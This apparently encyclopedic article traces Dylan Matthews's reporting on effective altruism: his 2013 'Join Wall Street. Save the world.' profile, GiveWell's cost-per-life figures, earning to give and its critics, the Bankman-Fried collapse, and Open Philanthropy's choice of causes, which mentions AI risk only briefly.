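# Dylan Matthews's early journalism on effective altruism, from "Join Wall Street. Save the world." to his reporting on AI risk

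## Dylan Matthews and effective altruism in 2013

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. It grew between 2007 and 2011 around a few small organisations in New York and Oxford. On 31 May 2013 the Washington Post published "Join Wall Street. Save the world.", reporter Dylan Matthews's profile of young professionals who had taken highly paid jobs so they could give away much of the money. Many general readers first learned of the movement from this article. Matthews kept writing about EA for more than a decade. In 2015 he objected to its interest in the risks of AI, and in 2026 he withdrew the objection.

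Matthews was 23 when the profile appeared in May 2013. He had started a blog in February 2004, just after turning fourteen, mainly so that he could rant about politics somewhere other than to his middle-school friends, as he recalls in *So It's Come to This*. At 19, while studying moral and political philosophy at Harvard, he went to work for Ezra Klein, who ran the Post's policy blog, Wonkblog, according to a 2010 profile quoted in The Daily Howler's *New Wonks on the Block* (2013). He contributed as a student and went full-time in 2012, according to a farewell memo from his editors reproduced in Washingtonian's *Ezra Klein Is Leaving the Washington Post* (2014). GiveWell's *A conversation with Dylan Matthews on 04/10/13* (2013) lists him as a Wonkblog staff reporter that April. Some accounts date his work at the Post from June 2013, which cannot be right because the profile had already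 appeared. He left with Klein in early 2014 to start the news site Vox and stayed there nearly twelve years. In December 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Dylan Matthews*, he joined that organisation, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until the previous month.

### Singer's argument

The moral case behind the movement is older than Matthews. In November 1971 some nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medicine. Keeping them alive for a year would cost £464 million, wrote the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, and all the aid so far came to about £65 million. Britain had given less than £15 million, and had already spent over £275 million on developing Concorde. Singer thought this indefensible, for private citizens as much as for governments. His argument runs:

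1. Suffering and dying for want of food, shelter or medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by donating, and what they would give up matters far less.
4. So they ought to donate, and they do wrong if they don't.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second premise, which Singer supports with a single example. A man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though he will muddy his clothes. Singer then denies that two differences between the pond and Bengal matter. The first is distance, but a child ten thousand miles away counts for as much as a neighbour's. The second is that millions of people could help the refugees, while the man at the pond may be alone. But he ought to wade in even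 if other people are standing by and doing nothing. Likewise, £5 from everyone would be enough, but if the others don't give, a donor who stops at £5 leaves people to die whom he could have saved.

Singer gave a strong and a moderate version of the second premise. Under the strong version, stated above, a donor should keep giving until another gift would cause as much suffering at home as it relieved abroad, which means living not much better than a refugee. Under the moderate version, people need to give up only what has no moral significance, such as new clothes bought for show. Singer believed the strong version but offered the moderate one to readers who would not accept it. He added that following even the moderate version would slow the consumer society down and might end it.

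Most people first respond that morality cannot require so much. Singer answered that how people ordinarily judge is no evidence of how they ought to judge, and that what seems reasonable depends on what others do, so giving half sounds absurd where a rich man who gives 5 percent is considered generous. As Timmerman points out in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015), Singer's argument is valid, so an objector has to name a false premise. Timmerman argues that the second premise is false. He imagines a woman called Lisa who passes hundreds of ponds every day for the rest of her life, each with a child drowning in it. Each rescue takes five minutes, during which thieves take another $200 from her bank account. Timmerman thinks Lisa must save a great many children, but if she may stop even once in eighty years to go to the theatre, the premise is false as stated.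 A reader who distrusts intuitions about Lisa has no better reason to trust the intuition about the single pond.

This is a good objection to the strong version, but a weaker one to the moderate version. Chappell and Meissner's *Study Guide* (2023) applies the moderate version to a whole pattern of giving instead of to each gift alone, so many trivial sacrifices can add up to a significant one that nobody is required to make. This makes the principle vague, because each reader must decide how large a total is too large. Sobel gives a different reply in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, arguing that a morality that lets the comfortable keep their money also burdens the people who go without help. Anyone who counts only the burden on givers as a "demand" has already assumed that letting harm happen matters less than causing it.

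### Three organisations

By 2013 three organisations had turned this argument into practical advice. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two young hedge-fund analysts, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities did the most with a donation. It published its reasoning at length and recommended very few charities. For the 2012 giving season, GiveWell's *Top charities* (2012) suggested that donors give 70 percent of their donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, 20 percent to GiveDirectly, which hands cash to poor people in Kenya, and 10 percent to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats children for parasitic worms.

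Two philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009. Its members pledged at least a tenth of their income for the rest of their working lives, at that time specifically to relieve poverty in the developing world. A tenth is far less than Singer's strong principle requires, but people can actually keep to it, which helps answer the worry about demandingness. The group also did research and did not simply take GiveWell's word. In July 2013 its research director, Robert Wiblin, asked Hassenfeld whether donors should hold on to their money for a few years in case something better than bed nets turned up (Giving What We Can, *Interview with GiveWell*, 2013). The next month its staff cross-examined Karnofsky, acting as "lawyers, not judges" (Giving What We Can, *A Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell*, 2013).

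MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, then an Oxford student, founded the third, 80,000 Hours, in 2011 to advise people on careers. They named it after the number of hours in a working life. Late that year, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can joined under a new umbrella body, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the movement got its name.

### What it costs to save a life

All three organisations relied on the cost per life saved, the estimated donation to a given charity that prevents one death on average. For bed nets, the estimate starts from randomised trials. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2012) cites a review of five such trials, which found that nets prevented 5.53 deaths a year for every 1,000 children under five whom they could cover. Preventing one death therefore takes about 181 child-years of protection. The number of child-years a net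 provides depends on how many people sleep under it (GiveWell assumed 1.8), how many of them are small children, and how long it lasts. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)* (2012) put the cost of delivering one additional net at $5.15 and the cost of saving a child's life at just under $2,300, or roughly 450 nets for each death prevented.

The figure had risen a good deal in six months. In the spring of 2012, GiveWell's *Update on Against Malaria Foundation's costs* had put it at about $1,600, using the same $5.15 net. Then Jonah Sinick, an analyst whom GiveWell had assigned to look for mistakes, noticed that nets were supposed to prevent more than five deaths per thousand small children each year, although malaria was killing only two or three per thousand in most of the countries concerned. GiveWell's *Revisiting the case for insecticide-treated nets (ITNs)* (2012) explains that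 the trials had counted deaths from every cause, and that nets apparently prevented some deaths that would not have been attributed to malaria. But the check also turned up a smaller problem, which was that child mortality had fallen by about 30 percent since the trials of the 1990s. If nets prevent a constant share of deaths, a dollar now saved 30 percent fewer lives, which raises the estimate from $1,600 to a little under $2,300 ($1,600 divided by 0.7).

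The Against Malaria Foundation was telling donors on its own website that $100 would save a life, based on 20 nets at $5 each. When a reader of GiveWell's blog raised this, the foundation's founder, Rob Mather, accepted that the number was probably too optimistic and offered a range of $100 to $500, but called GiveWell's figure too high. Karnofsky replied that GiveWell had seen no analysis to support the range. Singer, in a 2009 book, had asked readers to imagine saving a child for $200. GiveWell's figure was more than ten times that, and GiveWell still warned readers not to take it literally. It left out the nonfatal illness that nets prevent, and it relied on five old trials. The figure was useful for comparing charities but much less reliable as the price of saving a life, which is how newspapers tend to present it.

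Part of the difficulty is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened anyway. If a donor pays for 1,000 nets in a district where the government would otherwise have bought 400, the donor's counterfactual impact is 600 nets. GiveWell considered this in its 2012 review. The foundation had estimated a shortfall of 909,586 nets in Malawi and supplied 268,240, so GiveWell thought, on limited evidence, that those nets probably would not have been supplied otherwise. GiveWell later added a correction to its calculations. Its *Why is it so expensive to save lives?* (2021) gives an example in which $4,500 buys about 1,000 nets, which protect 1,431 people and reduce deaths among them from 12 a year to 11.4. Over the life of the nets, that comes to 1.3 deaths averted, which GiveWell reduces to about one to allow for other funders.

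Expected value accounts for uncertainty by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A campaign with a 1 percent chance of winning a reform that would save 1,000 lives has an expected value of 10 lives, twice that of a programme certain to save five, even though the campaign will achieve nothing 99 times out of 100. Chappell and Meissner make the same point with the pond, arguing that a passer-by who is unsure whether the child is drowning or playing should still wade in if the chance of drowning is high enough to justify the sacrifice.

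### Earning to give

If you know what it costs to save a life, you can work out how many lives a salary could save. Earning to give means choosing a high-paying job in order to donate a large part of the pay. The writer Brian Tomasik had urged activists to consider it in 2006, but the idea reached the public through a talk that MacAskill gave in Oxford in 2011. MacAskill, then a graduate student using his birth name, William Crouch, argued that someone who wanted an ethical career might do better to become a banker than to work for a charity. A banker's donations could pay the wages of several charity workers. The banker could also redirect donations to a better cause more easily than a charity worker could change careers.

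His other argument, about replacement, applied the idea of counterfactual impact to jobs. Suppose an aid worker saves ten lives a year, and the runner-up for the post would have saved nine. By taking the job, she saves one additional life a year. Suppose she instead takes a $100,000 job at a bank and gives away half her salary, while the person she displaced would have given 2 percent. She adds $48,000 a year to charity, which would save about 21 lives at GiveWell's 2012 figure. The example is hypothetical, and its result depends heavily on the numbers. It would reverse if the charity could not find a good second candidate, or if the banker lost interest in giving after three years.

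The British press reported on all this before any American paper did. In December 2010 the BBC reported that Ord, on an academic's salary, meant to live on about £20,000 a year and give away the rest, around £1 million over his career, and that his wife, a doctor, had made a similar promise. In November 2011 it covered MacAskill's case for banking. MacAskill went beyond Ord's example by suggesting that people could choose a job for its salary in order to give more, and the people Matthews interviewed in 2013 had acted on this idea.

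### The founders and existential risk

Early press coverage hardly mentioned the same people's interest in existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had brought the term into use in 2002, and from 2005 he ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Ord worked with the institute while he was building Giving What We Can. In 2010 he published a paper with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg on how to reason about catastrophes that experts judge almost impossible. Their main example was the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth.

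Expected value explains the attraction of reducing extinction risk. In a world of seven billion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 7,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. In 2013 Nick Beckstead, who had helped start Giving What We Can's first American chapter, finished a doctoral dissertation at Rutgers that took those generations into account and argued that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important.

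Karnofsky had also taken up the subject, though he was more sceptical. In May 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a Californian group that worked on the danger of advanced AI, and explained why he would not recommend it to donors. He disputed the institute's picture of how such systems would behave and doubted that the group was likely to make things safer, but he did not dismiss the topic as science fiction. Eleven months later, he interviewed Matthews about political advocacy while exploring what else philanthropy might fund. According to GiveWell's notes, they discussed farm subsidies, prisons, foreign aid and software patents, but not AI.

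## The 2013 profile "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

Matthews began the article with Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old with a computer science degree from MIT who wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm, which uses fast computers to make huge numbers of very quick trades. Trigg had taken the job because it paid well, and he gave much of his pay to the Against Malaria Foundation. He lived with three roommates and walked to work. "I wouldn't know how to spend a large amount of money," he told Matthews. Bolder Giving, a non-profit that encourages people to give more, has reprinted the article.

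### The donors and their sums

Matthews wrote that a quantitative analyst at Trigg's firm could earn well over $100,000 a year, and that $2,500 could save a life. Donating half of $100,000 would therefore save 20 lives a year. He attributed the $2,500 figure to the foundation, probably by mistake. The foundation had been advertising $100 a life the year before, and $2,500 is much closer to GiveWell's estimate of just under $2,300.

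Trigg's donations save 20 lives a year, but his choice of career accounts for only ten of them, because an academic on $50,000 who also gave away half would save ten. The cost of saving a life has also risen since 2013. In GiveWell's 2021 example it was about $4,500, and inflation explains only about $400 of the increase. At that cost, Trigg would save 11 lives a year and the academic between five and six. Trigg would still save twice as many, because a change in the cost affects both careers in the same proportion.

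Matthews then retold Singer's story of the drowning child and applied it to ordinary readers. The median American household earned about $50,000 in 2011, so the $2,500 needed to save a child's life was 5 percent of its income, and the child would gain far more than the family would lose. This example makes Singer's principle look less demanding than it is. Another $2,500 would save a second child, and the strong version of the principle, which Matthews quoted, would require the family to keep giving.

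Matthews presented GiveWell as the group that works out where to give. Older evaluators such as Charity Navigator checked charities for fraud and bloated administration, but did not compare how much good they did per dollar. Matt Wage, a Princeton graduate who worked in finance and gave away half his income, said that the roughly $40,000 cost of a guide dog for one blind American could instead cure between 400 and 2,000 people in poor countries of blindness from glaucoma, at about $20 each.

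At $20 each, $40,000 would pay for 2,000 treatments, while the lower figure of 400 implies a price of $100. Glaucoma is the wrong disease, however, because it destroys the optic nerve and no treatment restores the lost sight. Wage almost certainly meant trachoma, an infection that turns the eyelashes inward until they scratch the cornea. A cheap operation on the eyelid stops the scratching, but it mostly prevents further damage and seldom restores sight, so "cure" is too strong a word even for trachoma. The comparison still holds because the gap is so wide. Even at $1,000 per person, fifty times the printed price, the cost of the dog would save the sight of 40 people.

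Jeff Kaufman, a developer at Google, and his wife, Julia Wise, lived more frugally than anyone else in the article. They told Matthews that they had spent $10,000 in 2012, when they moved in with Kaufman's family, and that they gave away at least 45 percent of their income. In 2010 they had spent $164.44 a month on groceries and allowed themselves $38 a week each for everything inessential. Kaufman told Matthews that GiveWell's rigour had won them over. He recalls in *My Effective Altruism Timeline* (2013) that Wise found GiveWell's site in June 2009 and that he objected to cost per life saved as a measure. He told her that it worked for vaccinations but that nobody could calculate it for education or agricultural research. A year later he met Jonah Sinick at a wedding, and Sinick, who went on to check GiveWell's net figures, changed his mind. At the start of 2012 the couple switched their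 giving from Oxfam, where Wise worked, to GiveWell's top charity.

Matthews's most dramatic calculation compared Ord with the hedge fund manager John Paulson. Ord, an Oxford fellow on about $50,000, had promised to give away $1.5 million over his life. Paulson made $5 billion in 2010. If Paulson moved to a studio in Hoboken, lived on $30,000 and gave away the rest, Matthews wrote, one year of his giving would save 3,000 times more people than eighty years of Ord's. The arithmetic is correct, since $5 billion is about 3,300 times $1.5 million. But Matthews left out tax and assumed that the two-billionth dollar does as much good as the first. At GiveWell's figures of $5.15 a net and 1.8 people under each, $5 billion would cover about 1.75 billion people, roughly twice the population of sub-Saharan Africa at the time. Paulson would run out of people who needed nets long before he had spent the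 money, and would then have to fund something less effective.

The sum is also of very little use to a graduate choosing a job. Paulson had one of the best years in the history of finance. A newcomer would need about a one in 3,300 chance of a year like that for its expected value to match Ord's pledge, and almost nobody has odds that good.

### What Matthews qualified and what he left out

Matthews wrote that Ord, MacAskill and their organisations did not consider earning to give the best choice for everyone, or even for most people. They also recommended policy work, advocacy and scientific research. MacAskill had no plans to work in London's financial district, because he thought he could do more by influencing other people. Matthews added that none of these alternatives had results as "immediate, obvious and large" as earning to give, so readers could easily forget the qualification.

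Matthews quoted no critics. The closest he came to an objection was a sentence saying that philosophers had found Singer's demands preposterous. He ended with Singer, then 66, who called earning to give one of the most ethical careers a person could choose, and more ethical than his own. Singer applied MacAskill's argument about replacement to his own profession, saying that a few philosophers have great influence but most philosophy professors achieve little that someone else in the job would not.

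Matthews also left out AI and every other threat to humanity's future, and he mentioned Singer's work for animals only as part of Singer's biography. A reporter could easily have found these interests in the movement. Five months later, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A New Donor Movement Seeks to Put Data Ahead of Passion* (2013) covered animal charities and quoted Nick Beckstead and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). Muehlhauser argued that the best use of limited resources was to make sure the far future goes well. Matthews's narrower focus made his story clearer, because readers can compare a salary with the price of a bed net.

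### Objections to earning to give

Among the friendly early reactions, The Billfold's *Making Big Bucks and Saving the World* called Trigg admirable. David Brooks, in his New York Times column, thought Trigg was earnest and would probably save many lives if he kept to his plan, but doubted that he would keep to it. Brooks wrote that people come to resemble those they spend their days with, so a donor in finance would gradually become "more hedge fund, less malaria".

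This is a prediction, and there was some evidence for it. A reader reposted a comment in *David Brooks from the NY Times writes on earning to give*, a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. The commenter had been at college with "dozens of Jason Triggs" who planned to give away 20, 30 or 50 percent of their pay. Some did so for a couple of years, but then they bought houses, married or gave up consulting to teach. The commenter guessed that their average gift had fallen to 5 percent or less. That is one person's guess about his friends, but it is believable. The gifts made before a lapse still do good, though. Giving $50,000 a year for two years would save 40 lives at Matthews's price, so a donor who expects to weaken has a reason to give early and to make friends with other donors.

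Brooks also feared that someone who works for a distant good will come to love humanity in general and neglect the people nearby. He offered no example, and Wise and Kaufman, the couple in the article, do not fit the description. They had discussed giving for about a year before he was convinced, they lived with his family, and she had saved up to train as a social worker. Beckstead told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that many people in the movement would not call it passionless, because their passion is working out how to do the most good.

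His last and, he thought, most important objection was that a person who takes a job mainly to fund charity turns himself into a means, "a machine for the redistribution of wealth". He argued that a life is more than its results, and that someone who cares deeply about dying children in Africa or Bangladesh should probably go there. Many people would be miserable in a job they took only for the money, and they would probably be bad at it. But people have always taken dull jobs to support their families, and nobody thinks this makes them machines. He also ignored whether a programmer with no medical training could help as much in Bangladesh as the local health workers that programmer's salary could pay.

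In a response to the coverage, 80,000 Hours complained that many readers thought it considered earning to give the best path for most people. The group believed it was the best path for only a fraction of people, and wrote that whether a particular person should do it depends on the cause and many other facts.

Brooks saw nothing wrong with hedge funds as such, but other critics do. In Jacobin's *College Students* (2024), a Georgetown alumnus reports that finance took nearly a quarter of the university's new graduates who went into work, and argues that this flow of graduates to Wall Street has made the world significantly worse. If so, we have to subtract the harm Trigg did at work from the 20 lives credited to his donations. If his firm merely took money from other traders, his donations moved $50,000 from investors to children at risk of malaria, which is a large gain on Singer's reasoning.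 If the firm's trading also made a market crash more likely, we should subtract that harm too, but nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

Defenders often reply that someone else would take the job anyway, write similar software and keep the salary, so the harm would happen either way and the only difference is the donations. *Earning to give*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats MacAskill's similar point that charity workers are usually replaceable too.

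Taken alone, this reply would excuse almost anything. When MacAskill made the case again in the Post about two years after the profile, Philanthropy Daily joked that international drug lords agreed with him. A cartel can replace its accountant too, but the accountant is still responsible for what he does. Workers also replace one another less completely than the reply implies. More applicants make hiring a little cheaper, so the industry grows a little. If ten extra applicants lead to two extra traders, each applicant adds a fifth of a trader's harm. The reply therefore works best for jobs that do little harm. The point about charities depends on their having good applicants to spare, which 80,000 Hours had come to doubt by 2015.

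### How typical the donors were

The people in the profile gave far more than most people who called themselves effective altruists. A critic had noticed that the median donation among effective altruists in LessWrong's annual reader survey was apparently zero. Gwern Branwen's *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014* checks this using two years of answers from 2,253 people. The median reported donation was $100 a year among effective altruists and $42.50 among everyone else. If saving a life costs $2,500, someone giving $100 a year would take 25 years to save one person.

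The respondents were young, with a median age of 25, and 905 of them were students. Branwen estimated that effective altruists gave three or four times as much as others of the same age and income, although only 347 people had answered all the questions the estimate required. He doubted that the difference would last. A 20-year-old who gives $60 instead of $20 has not added much if he would have become a generous 50-year-old anyway. The survey's organiser, a trainee doctor who wrote as Yvain, was giving about $5,000 a year by then. He said that five years earlier he would have written enthusiastically about giving but reported donating $0.

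These are self-reported gifts from readers of a single forum, many of whom had never made a pledge. In late 2013, Giving What We Can had a little over 300 members, who had pledged at least a tenth of their income. Even among them, giving half would have been unusual.

### What became of the idea

Trigg left the hedge fund, but at 27 he was still donating half his earnings, now as a programmer for a Chinese banking company, according to a passage by MacAskill that Philanthropy Daily quotes. Brooks's prediction had not come true so far, though two years of one man's life cannot settle it. Kaufman later left Google for Wave, a start-up that let people send money to East Africa, according to Swarthmore College's *Listen*. Kaufman explains in *Trying to Do More Good* that earning money had made sense at first because very little funding was available, even for projects he thought extremely valuable.

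By July 2015 the people who had popularised earning to give agreed that money was no longer the main shortage. In an article for 80,000 Hours, MacAskill reported that he and three colleagues had each estimated what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, if open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. Their answers were 10, 15, 15 and 20 percent. Effective altruist organisations were now finding it harder to hire good people than to raise funds. The foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, planned to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years and needed people who could spend the money well. Among people who considered global poverty the most important cause and cash transfers one of the best remedies, MacAskill thought a larger share should earn to give, because that field can absorb a lot of money.

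He also regretted how he had presented the idea. 80,000 Hours had relied on it heavily in its marketing and had not pushed back when journalists wanted to focus on it. He had not realised how well people would remember it, or how often they would mistake it for all of the group's advice. Matthews had printed the qualification in 2013, but a headline telling people to join Wall Street was bound to be more memorable than a paragraph about other careers.

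Not everyone in the movement accepted the new figure. In *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, Hurford suggested about 50 percent, and perhaps as many as 80. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job* describes others who took the correction too far and concluded that 80,000 Hours now considered earning to give a bad choice for almost everyone. In June 2026 the group's website still listed earning to give among the top career paths, below a separate list of careers in AI.

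### Sam Bankman-Fried

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's November 2013 article opened with Sam Bankman-Fried, an MIT student who cared about animals and had thought of working for the Humane League, a charity that opposes cruelty on farms. He was seriously considering a six-figure job in finance instead, because his donations would let the charity "hire many people" and achieve more than he could by handing out leaflets. *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2022) quotes the Vox writer Sigal Samuel's account that MacAskill had helped persuade Bankman-Fried over lunch.

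Bankman-Fried became a trader, then founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and grew extremely rich. FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their money and found that billions of dollars were missing. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. 80,000 Hours had presented him as a model of earning to give. It says in *Our mistakes* that it deeply regrets this and has changed how it vets such stories.

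Matthews gave his own verdict that December in Vox, whose journalism Bankman-Fried had helped to fund. In *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), he blamed a culture that he called "deeply immature and myopic", in which philosophy had too much influence. He argued that, on what was known at the time, the problem was not earning to give itself, billionaires' money or longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. He wanted the movement to take fewer risks and copy the working practices of older foundations.

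The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2022), in *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, agreed with Matthews that the movement was immature and too dismissive of ordinary safeguards, but not that philosophy was to blame. He argued that no philosophical theory recommends putting one young man in charge of everything, and that replacing 30-year-old philosophers with equally young activists would not help. He thought the movement needed people with more experience of running institutions.

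Matthews was right that earning to give does not lead people to steal. Trigg and Kaufman gave away large shares of their pay for years without hurting anyone. But his 2013 comparison of Paulson with Ord gives donors a reason to gamble. People who earn for themselves avoid betting everything because they get less from a second million dollars than from the first, whereas a donor's second million saves about as many lives as the first. A donor may therefore be attracted to a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the money and a 49 percent chance of losing it all, since it returns an average of $1.02 per dollar. A donor who takes that bet ten times in a row has about one chance in 840 of having anything left.

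## Other early pieces and his closeness to the movement

In the same month as the profile, Matthews wrote in the Post about research suggesting that cash is "more effective than most programs providing goods like food or housing". GiveDirectly, the charity that hands out money in Kenya, quoted the line on its website in *Evidence behind unconditional cash transfers captured the media's attention in May*. Matthews kept writing about the movement's favourite charities after he moved to Vox. By 2015 he was also writing about large donors, including a financier who had given $150 million to Yale and a couple with $8 billion to give away.

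### Cash, deworming and a gift to Yale

Episcopal Café's *Want to end poverty?* quotes one of his Vox articles on giving cash to poor people, which described a randomised trial in Kenya. People who received money from GiveDirectly built up more assets and were happier and less hungry than people who received none. Matthews noted that voters and politicians still prefer to hand out food, housing or health care because they fear that poor people will misuse cash. He then cited a new World Bank paper in which David Evans and Anna Popova found that recipients generally did not spend more on alcohol and tobacco.

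Cash is not always better than gifts in kind, though, and GiveWell had recommended bed nets ahead of it. A treated net also protects the neighbours by killing mosquitoes that would have bitten them, but a family has little reason to consider that benefit when deciding whether to buy one.

In December 2014 he wrote a holiday giving guide that covered deworming, free bed nets and cash. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Vox's holiday giving guide features IPA & evidence-based charities* (2014), he also recommended "meta charities", which help other people's money do more good and so can return more than a dollar for each dollar they receive. He named GiveWell and Innovations for Poverty Action, a research group that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes. If a dollar of research moves $10 from one charity to another that does twice as much good per dollar, it achieves five times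 as much as a dollar given directly to the better charity. The result depends on how much money the research moves, which is hard to measure.

Deworming had the weakest evidence of the three. Much of the case for it came from a trial in Kenyan schools, and in July 2015 researchers in London reanalysed the data and found errors that had inflated some of the benefits. GiveWell kept recommending deworming because of its expected value. The pills are so cheap that even a modest chance of raising children's later incomes would justify the cost, but donors who want to be sure of helping someone have good reason to prefer nets. Matthews's next guide, *These are the charities where your money will do the most good* (2015), included a photograph of two Kenyan children who had just swallowed their pills.

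He was much angrier in May 2015, when the financier Stephen Schwarzman gave Yale $150 million. Matthews called the gift "a gigantic, immoral waste of money" and suggested funding bed nets, deworming, GiveDirectly, Open Philanthropy or the Gates Foundation instead. At $2,500 per life saved, the figure he had used in 2013, the money would have saved 60,000 people if bed net charities could have used that much.

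Future of Capitalism's *Schwarzman Gift* (2015) objected that without Harvard, Bill Gates might never have made the billions that his foundation now spends on public health. That is an argument for having universities, but Yale would have existed without Schwarzman's gift. The objection would work only if his gift made another Gates more likely.

### How Open Philanthropy chose its causes

On 24 April 2015 Matthews published *You have $8 billion*, a profile of Open Philanthropy. The $8 billion belonged to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and six full-time employees were trying to rank every plausible way of spending it. Matthews called the project the biggest test so far of GiveWell's empirical approach, in a passage that andoatnp (2015) posted in the MetaFilter thread *Better charity through research*.

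The funder has three criteria for a cause, which Karnofsky lists in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*:

- Importance is the number of people a problem affects and how badly it affects them.
- Neglectedness is how little other people are already doing about it. The first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the thousandth.
- Tractability is how much progress additional money could make.

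Tuna told O'Neil (2015, *Facebook Fortune*) that she wanted to find the causes where "our marginal funding" would do the most to improve other people's lives.

Matthews showed how this worked for prisons and recessions. Prison is so harsh that keeping people out of it does them a great deal of good. Recessions hurt millions of people, and a campaign to change how the Federal Reserve sets interest rates costs very little by comparison. Suppose a $1 million grant to campaigners raises the chance of avoiding a recession by one in a thousand, and that the recession would put a million people out of work for a year. In expectation, the grant prevents 1,000 years of unemployment, at a cost of $1,000 per year prevented. But if the grant raises the chance by only one in 100,000, each year prevented costs $100,000. Nobody can run a trial to find out which number is right, and Matthews ended the profile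 by discussing how hard it is to compare such different causes.

In the same article, he covered AI and pandemics as possible global catastrophes that could harm future generations. He wrote that doing the most good might mean giving cash to poor Ugandans or distributing nets, but that it might also mean funding research into "how to prevent AI from killing us all". Less than four months later, in his conference report, he objected to the movement's interest in AI. In 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority, and that Open Philanthropy was placing a larger bet on it that year than on its other focus areas.

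Several MetaFilter readers were surprised that the profile did not discuss climate change. Under the three criteria, a huge problem can rank low if other people already spend heavily on it. Readers put worldwide investment in renewable energy at $175 billion a year, so the couple's entire fortune would have added less than 5 percent to one year's total. But one pointed out that most of this money went to mature technologies, while wave and tidal power were short of research funds. This is a good reply, because a well-funded field can still contain neglected projects.

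Another reader thought it odd to dismiss climate change yet try to influence the Federal Reserve, and called the method "vague, handwavy, and biased". That description is too harsh for GiveWell's work on nets, which was based on trials, but Open Philanthropy was applying the same habits to questions that no trials had addressed. Its staff had criteria for what to estimate, but for something like monetary policy the estimates were still largely guesses.

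A third complaint was about the journalism. The reader wrote that established foundations and government agencies also choose their grantees with care, and that by treating the newcomers as exceptional, Matthews had produced something close to "ad copy". Another commenter said that Matthews did raise concerns about the staff's lack of diversity near the end of the piece.

### The interview with Peter Singer

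Singer's 2015 book, *The Most Good You Can Do*, discusses extinction. When Matthews interviewed him that year, he asked which existential risk concerned Singer most and whether any had an especially compelling story of how the disaster would unfold.

Singer said he also looked for a compelling story about how to reduce the risk, and he could tell one about asteroids. Astronomers have to find out whether any are on course to hit the Earth, which NASA was already doing, and then engineers have to work out how to deflect them. He found bioterrorism harder, because better security might help but the best strategy was not obvious. He found it very hard to see what anyone could do "at this stage" about a takeover by artificial intelligence.

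Matthews had asked which danger was worst, but Singer mainly said which was easiest to reduce. He was right that something can be done about asteroids. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one and measurably changed its orbit. But the easiest risk to reduce may also be a tiny one. Ord later put the chance of an asteroid or comet destroying humanity's future within a century at about one in a million, and the chance for AI at about one in ten. On those figures, eliminating the asteroid risk would do no more good than reducing the AI risk by one part in 100,000. NASA was also already paying to search for asteroids, so they were less neglected.

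Singer's doubt about AI was reasonable in 2015, because donating to reduce a risk is a bad use of money if nobody knows how to reduce it, however large the risk is. But he had said only that he could not yet see what to do, so his doubt would no longer apply if someone found a way to reduce the risk. A donor who shared his doubt could still pay researchers to look for one.

### How far the articles reached

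There is little evidence of how many people these articles brought to effective altruism. One website's thread on the Open Philanthropy profile drew 62 comments, many of them hostile, and 21 users marked it as a favourite. Open Philanthropy's *In the News* lists the profile among selected coverage of its work, but that doesn't show how many people read it.

Surveys of effective altruists ask where they first heard of the movement. Even if many named Vox or the Post, that would be poor evidence of Matthews's influence, because other people at both outlets also wrote about it. The surveys also miss readers who gave to a recommended charity but never joined the movement. And they can't measure his counterfactual impact, since someone who found the movement through one of his articles might have found it a year later through a friend.

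### From source to colleague

Matthews was a source for the movement before he wrote its best-known profile. GiveWell published a conversation with him on 10 April 2013, seven weeks before the profile, as part of its first look at political advocacy. Open Philanthropy's *Dylan Matthews, Staff Reporter, Wonkblog at the Washington Post* (2013) records that he and GiveWell discussed what a funder can pay for, when it is likely to work, and which political issues are both important for human welfare and "tractable". He explained the same two tests, importance and tractability, to Vox readers in 2015.

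Matthews also knew people in the movement socially. While reporting the 2015 profile, he went to a Super Bowl party at Karnofsky's house, which he described in the article. A MetaFilter commenter said Matthews had admitted to being good friends with people at GiveWell. If he had, he told readers what they needed to know, though they still couldn't tell how much the friendships changed the story.

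Years later, in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthews wrote that he identified as an effective altruist, donated to GiveWell and had signed Giving What We Can's pledge, and that many of his friends were effective altruists. He had also given a kidney to a stranger and written about it for Vox. His interest went back to university. He had seriously considered graduate school in philosophy, but some of his mentors thought that if he was serious about consequentialism (the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results), other careers would do more good, which is close to the advice 80,000 Hours gives.

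Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, the funder he profiled. He is in charge of several areas, including state capacity, within a $120 million fund that aims to speed up economic growth and technological progress. He took the job more than ten years after the profile, so it is no evidence that he wrote the profile with a job in mind.

### Who paid for Future Perfect

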